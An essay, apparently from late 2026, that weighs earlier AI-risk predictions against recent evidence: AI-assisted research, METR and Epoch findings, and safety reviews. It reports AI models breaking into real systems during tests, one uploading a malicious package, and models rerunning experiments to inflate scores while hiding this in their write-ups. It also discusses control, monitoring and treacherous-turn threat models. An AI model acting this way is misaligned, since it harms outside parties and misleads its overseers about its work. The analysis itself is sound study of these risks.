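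But mathematics is close to an ideal subject for a machine. A computer can check a proof within minutes or hours, so a model can practise on millions of problems without human help, much as AlphaZero did with chess. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so the proof has no bearing on Kelly's argument that experiments will slow medical research. Nor does it test LeCun's view that language models are useless for learning about the physical world. But his 2023 bet that such models would disappear within five years looks likely to fail. With a year and a half to go, the strongest public systems are still language models.

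The main lesson about the speed of AI progress is that money, computing power and a great deal of engineering can produce a system that contributes new ideas. Companies used them to make Claude, which then helped to supply an insight that mathematicians had lacked for 167 years. Anyone who expected AI to stall until somebody thought of something new has to allow that machines may now do some of that thinking.

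### How "AI 2027" has done

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, is the best-known dated scenario from the alarmed side. In it, a leading American company has AI that can take over its programming by March 2027, then AI that can take over its research, and a superintelligence by about the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the machines later exterminate humanity. The dates came from the course of events the authors considered most likely, but most of them thought a later date at least as probable.

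*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own scenario, found that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, and AI was speeding up programming less than expected. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. By October, Todd put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's.

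A slower pace moves the dates by less than many critics assume. AI 2027 placed the milestone in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would come after about 35 months, in March 2028, and at 90 per cent it would come in about May 2027. AI 2027 has therefore been too early, but by a margin that looks small next to the errors of people who expected nothing of the kind for decades. Its important milestones still lie ahead, and an accurate revenue forecast doesn't show whether the machines in its final chapter would turn on people.

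### Has AI begun to improve itself?

Good and the younger Yudkowsky expected a machine to redesign itself and suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Nothing like that has happened. The best measure of general progress comes from METR, which estimates how long tasks take people and then finds the longest ones that the best models can usually complete. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of these tasks had been doubling every four months. Several companies have also remained close competitors, as Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky.

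Whether this progress counts as gradual depends partly on how it is measured. Doubling every four months is an eightfold rise each year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart but a steepening curve on a linear one. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a test score can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, since one extra point may mean a trivial gain in ability or an enormous one. A more basic reason not to declare Hanson right is that Good expected the explosion to begin when machines did the designing, and until very recently people did nearly all of it.

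AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei's missed forecast was too early but not absurd. But code is only one part of research, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and more investment in the organisation. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a top Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

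These statements are hard to reconcile. Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for any help that AI gives its makers. Or AI may be doing a growing share of the work while the problems get harder, so that progress continues at the same pace, which would be the diminishing returns that Chalmers's critics had in mind. An executive also has reasons to make the company's products sound as if they build themselves, and people writing a safety report have reasons to sound calm.

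Researchers outside the AI companies have tested whether a model can do AI research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and allowing for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

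The training data of two newer models probably included descriptions of the human method. These models did better but still fell short of the original, so the models' trouble was partly in carrying out ideas, not just in having them. Owen and Bye write that AI is far from automating its own research and that progress is exceptionally fast. One training method is a small sample, and newer models had already replaced the ones behind the main results when the article came out.

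Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65 per cent. Three weeks later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten OpenAI's best model, which averaged 65 per cent, by 17 points, but that no model had met the standard for an employee on any task. METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended trials and was not surprised by the results.

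### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is nevertheless speeding up its own development comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team saw data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that extra computing power did not explain this. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

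The estimate varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, although METR was free to publish its broad conclusions.

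A model can fail Epoch AI's test and still speed up work at Anthropic. A researcher who already knows which experiment to run saves a lot of time if AI writes the code in minutes. If coding takes half the time of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes twice as fast, but further improvements in coding can't speed it up more. For that, AI has to take over the other half, which includes choosing what to try and judging the results. Models still do badly on these tasks.

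Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. All of them now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, 2027 will bring AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

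Lifland and colleagues support their date with several methods, most of which point to 2027. But the methods are not independent, because more than one starts from METR's estimate, and METR's range includes almost no acceleration. They also admit that they published in a hurry and may have made errors. The forecasting model gave a 4 per cent chance to something its owners now believe has happened, so it needs repair before anyone relies on its next date. But the error was an underestimate, so it does not support the sceptics.

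The prediction that a single machine would leap ahead by rewriting itself has failed so far. Predictions of a slower process, in which AI does more and more of its developers' work, have held up well. Nobody yet knows whether this slower process will lead to such a leap.

### The break-ins of 2026

The third set of predictions concerns what AI systems do when they can cause harm. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's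 models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which do not include a separate one that British government testers reported. Anthropic was investigating its own product and had an interest in finding carelessness instead of deceit, but it did call its models misaligned when it could have blamed the incidents entirely on the faulty connection.

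Of these incidents, the Hugging Face case best fits instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different goals will seek the same means. The models broke in to get the answers to a test, although nobody had given them the goal of stealing anything. Omohundro predicted much the same behavior from his chess robot.

The four Anthropic cases fit less well. The testers had asked the models to hack, so the models did not need to discover hacking as a means to some other end. The models attacked the wrong targets while doing their assignment. Anthropic's published findings include no case of a model trying to survive, prevent changes to its goals or gather resources for later, the means that make Bostrom's paperclip machine frightening.

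The four cases are also the opposite of Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well only while people are testing it. Claude behaved badly after the testers had told it that it was in a test. This is reassuring about deceit but still worrying, because a model that acts without restraint in simulations is safe only to the extent that it can tell them from the real world, and Claude failed to do so in all four cases.

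LeCun, or Narayanan and Kapoor, could reasonably describe this as ordinary engineering failure. Somebody connected a test system to the internet by mistake, and somebody gave the models false information about where they were. The least-privilege rule that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have stopped the models at the first step. On this reading, the remedy is better test environments, which don't require a theory about the goals of intelligent machines.

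The two explanations are compatible, because the mistake with the connection explains how the models reached the outside systems, and their single-minded pursuit of the task explains why they went in. A careful human security tester who saw signs that a target was real would have stopped and asked, even if the employer had set up the exercise badly. The models noticed such signs and carried on. These events are closer to Wiener's bottle factory, which goes on making bottles after its owner should have stopped it, than to a machine that plots to take over.

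The incidents therefore support a modest form of the alarmed argument, that capable systems sometimes take harmful steps nobody wanted because those steps help with the task. They don't support the stronger claim that such systems will seek lasting power over people. They also refute an assumption on the sceptical side, that a machine with no wish to dominate will keep to its job unless a malicious person directs it elsewhere.

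Other evidence about honesty is less favourable to the models. In Epoch AI's research test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, someone who read only the write-ups would have believed the models had succeeded.

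### Low risk, for what reason?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe. In their October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the models the company had that July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

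Sceptics were right that the systems of mid-2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR's reason for judging the risk low stops applying as the models improve. Those who are alarmed can't point to a near miss on the scale they fear. A month later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different danger, that of AI automating research. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

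METR is finding it harder to tell when the reason no longer holds. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November review of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Researchers need harder tasks to distinguish better models, and these take people a long time to complete, so each new measurement costs more than the last.

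### What nobody has been able to test

The most important claim in the debate, that people could not control a system far more capable than themselves, is still untested because no such system exists. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain it is true, while LeCun is confident that engineers could control such a system. People could shut down, study and retrain every model that misbehaved in 2026. Success at this shows that people can manage systems weaker than themselves in most respects, which both sides already believed.

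Several other claims can't be tested until the same event happens. Nobody has seen how fast research goes when machines do all of it, so the intelligence explosion that Good predicted and the diminishing returns that his critics expect are both still possible. Nobody has given a machine a real opportunity to take lasting power and seen whether it did. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor describe have never faced an attacker more capable than the defenders. The institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to stop serving people still depend on people's work.

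Mathematics offers a small preview of how people might supervise more capable machines. Claude outpaced Alpöge there, but he did not have to trust it or read 17 million lines, because a simple, reliable program checked every step. The same may be possible wherever people have such a checker. Epoch AI's researchers had none when they received the two models' reports on a new training method. They found what was wrong by going through the work themselves, which they could do because they still understood the subject better than the models did.
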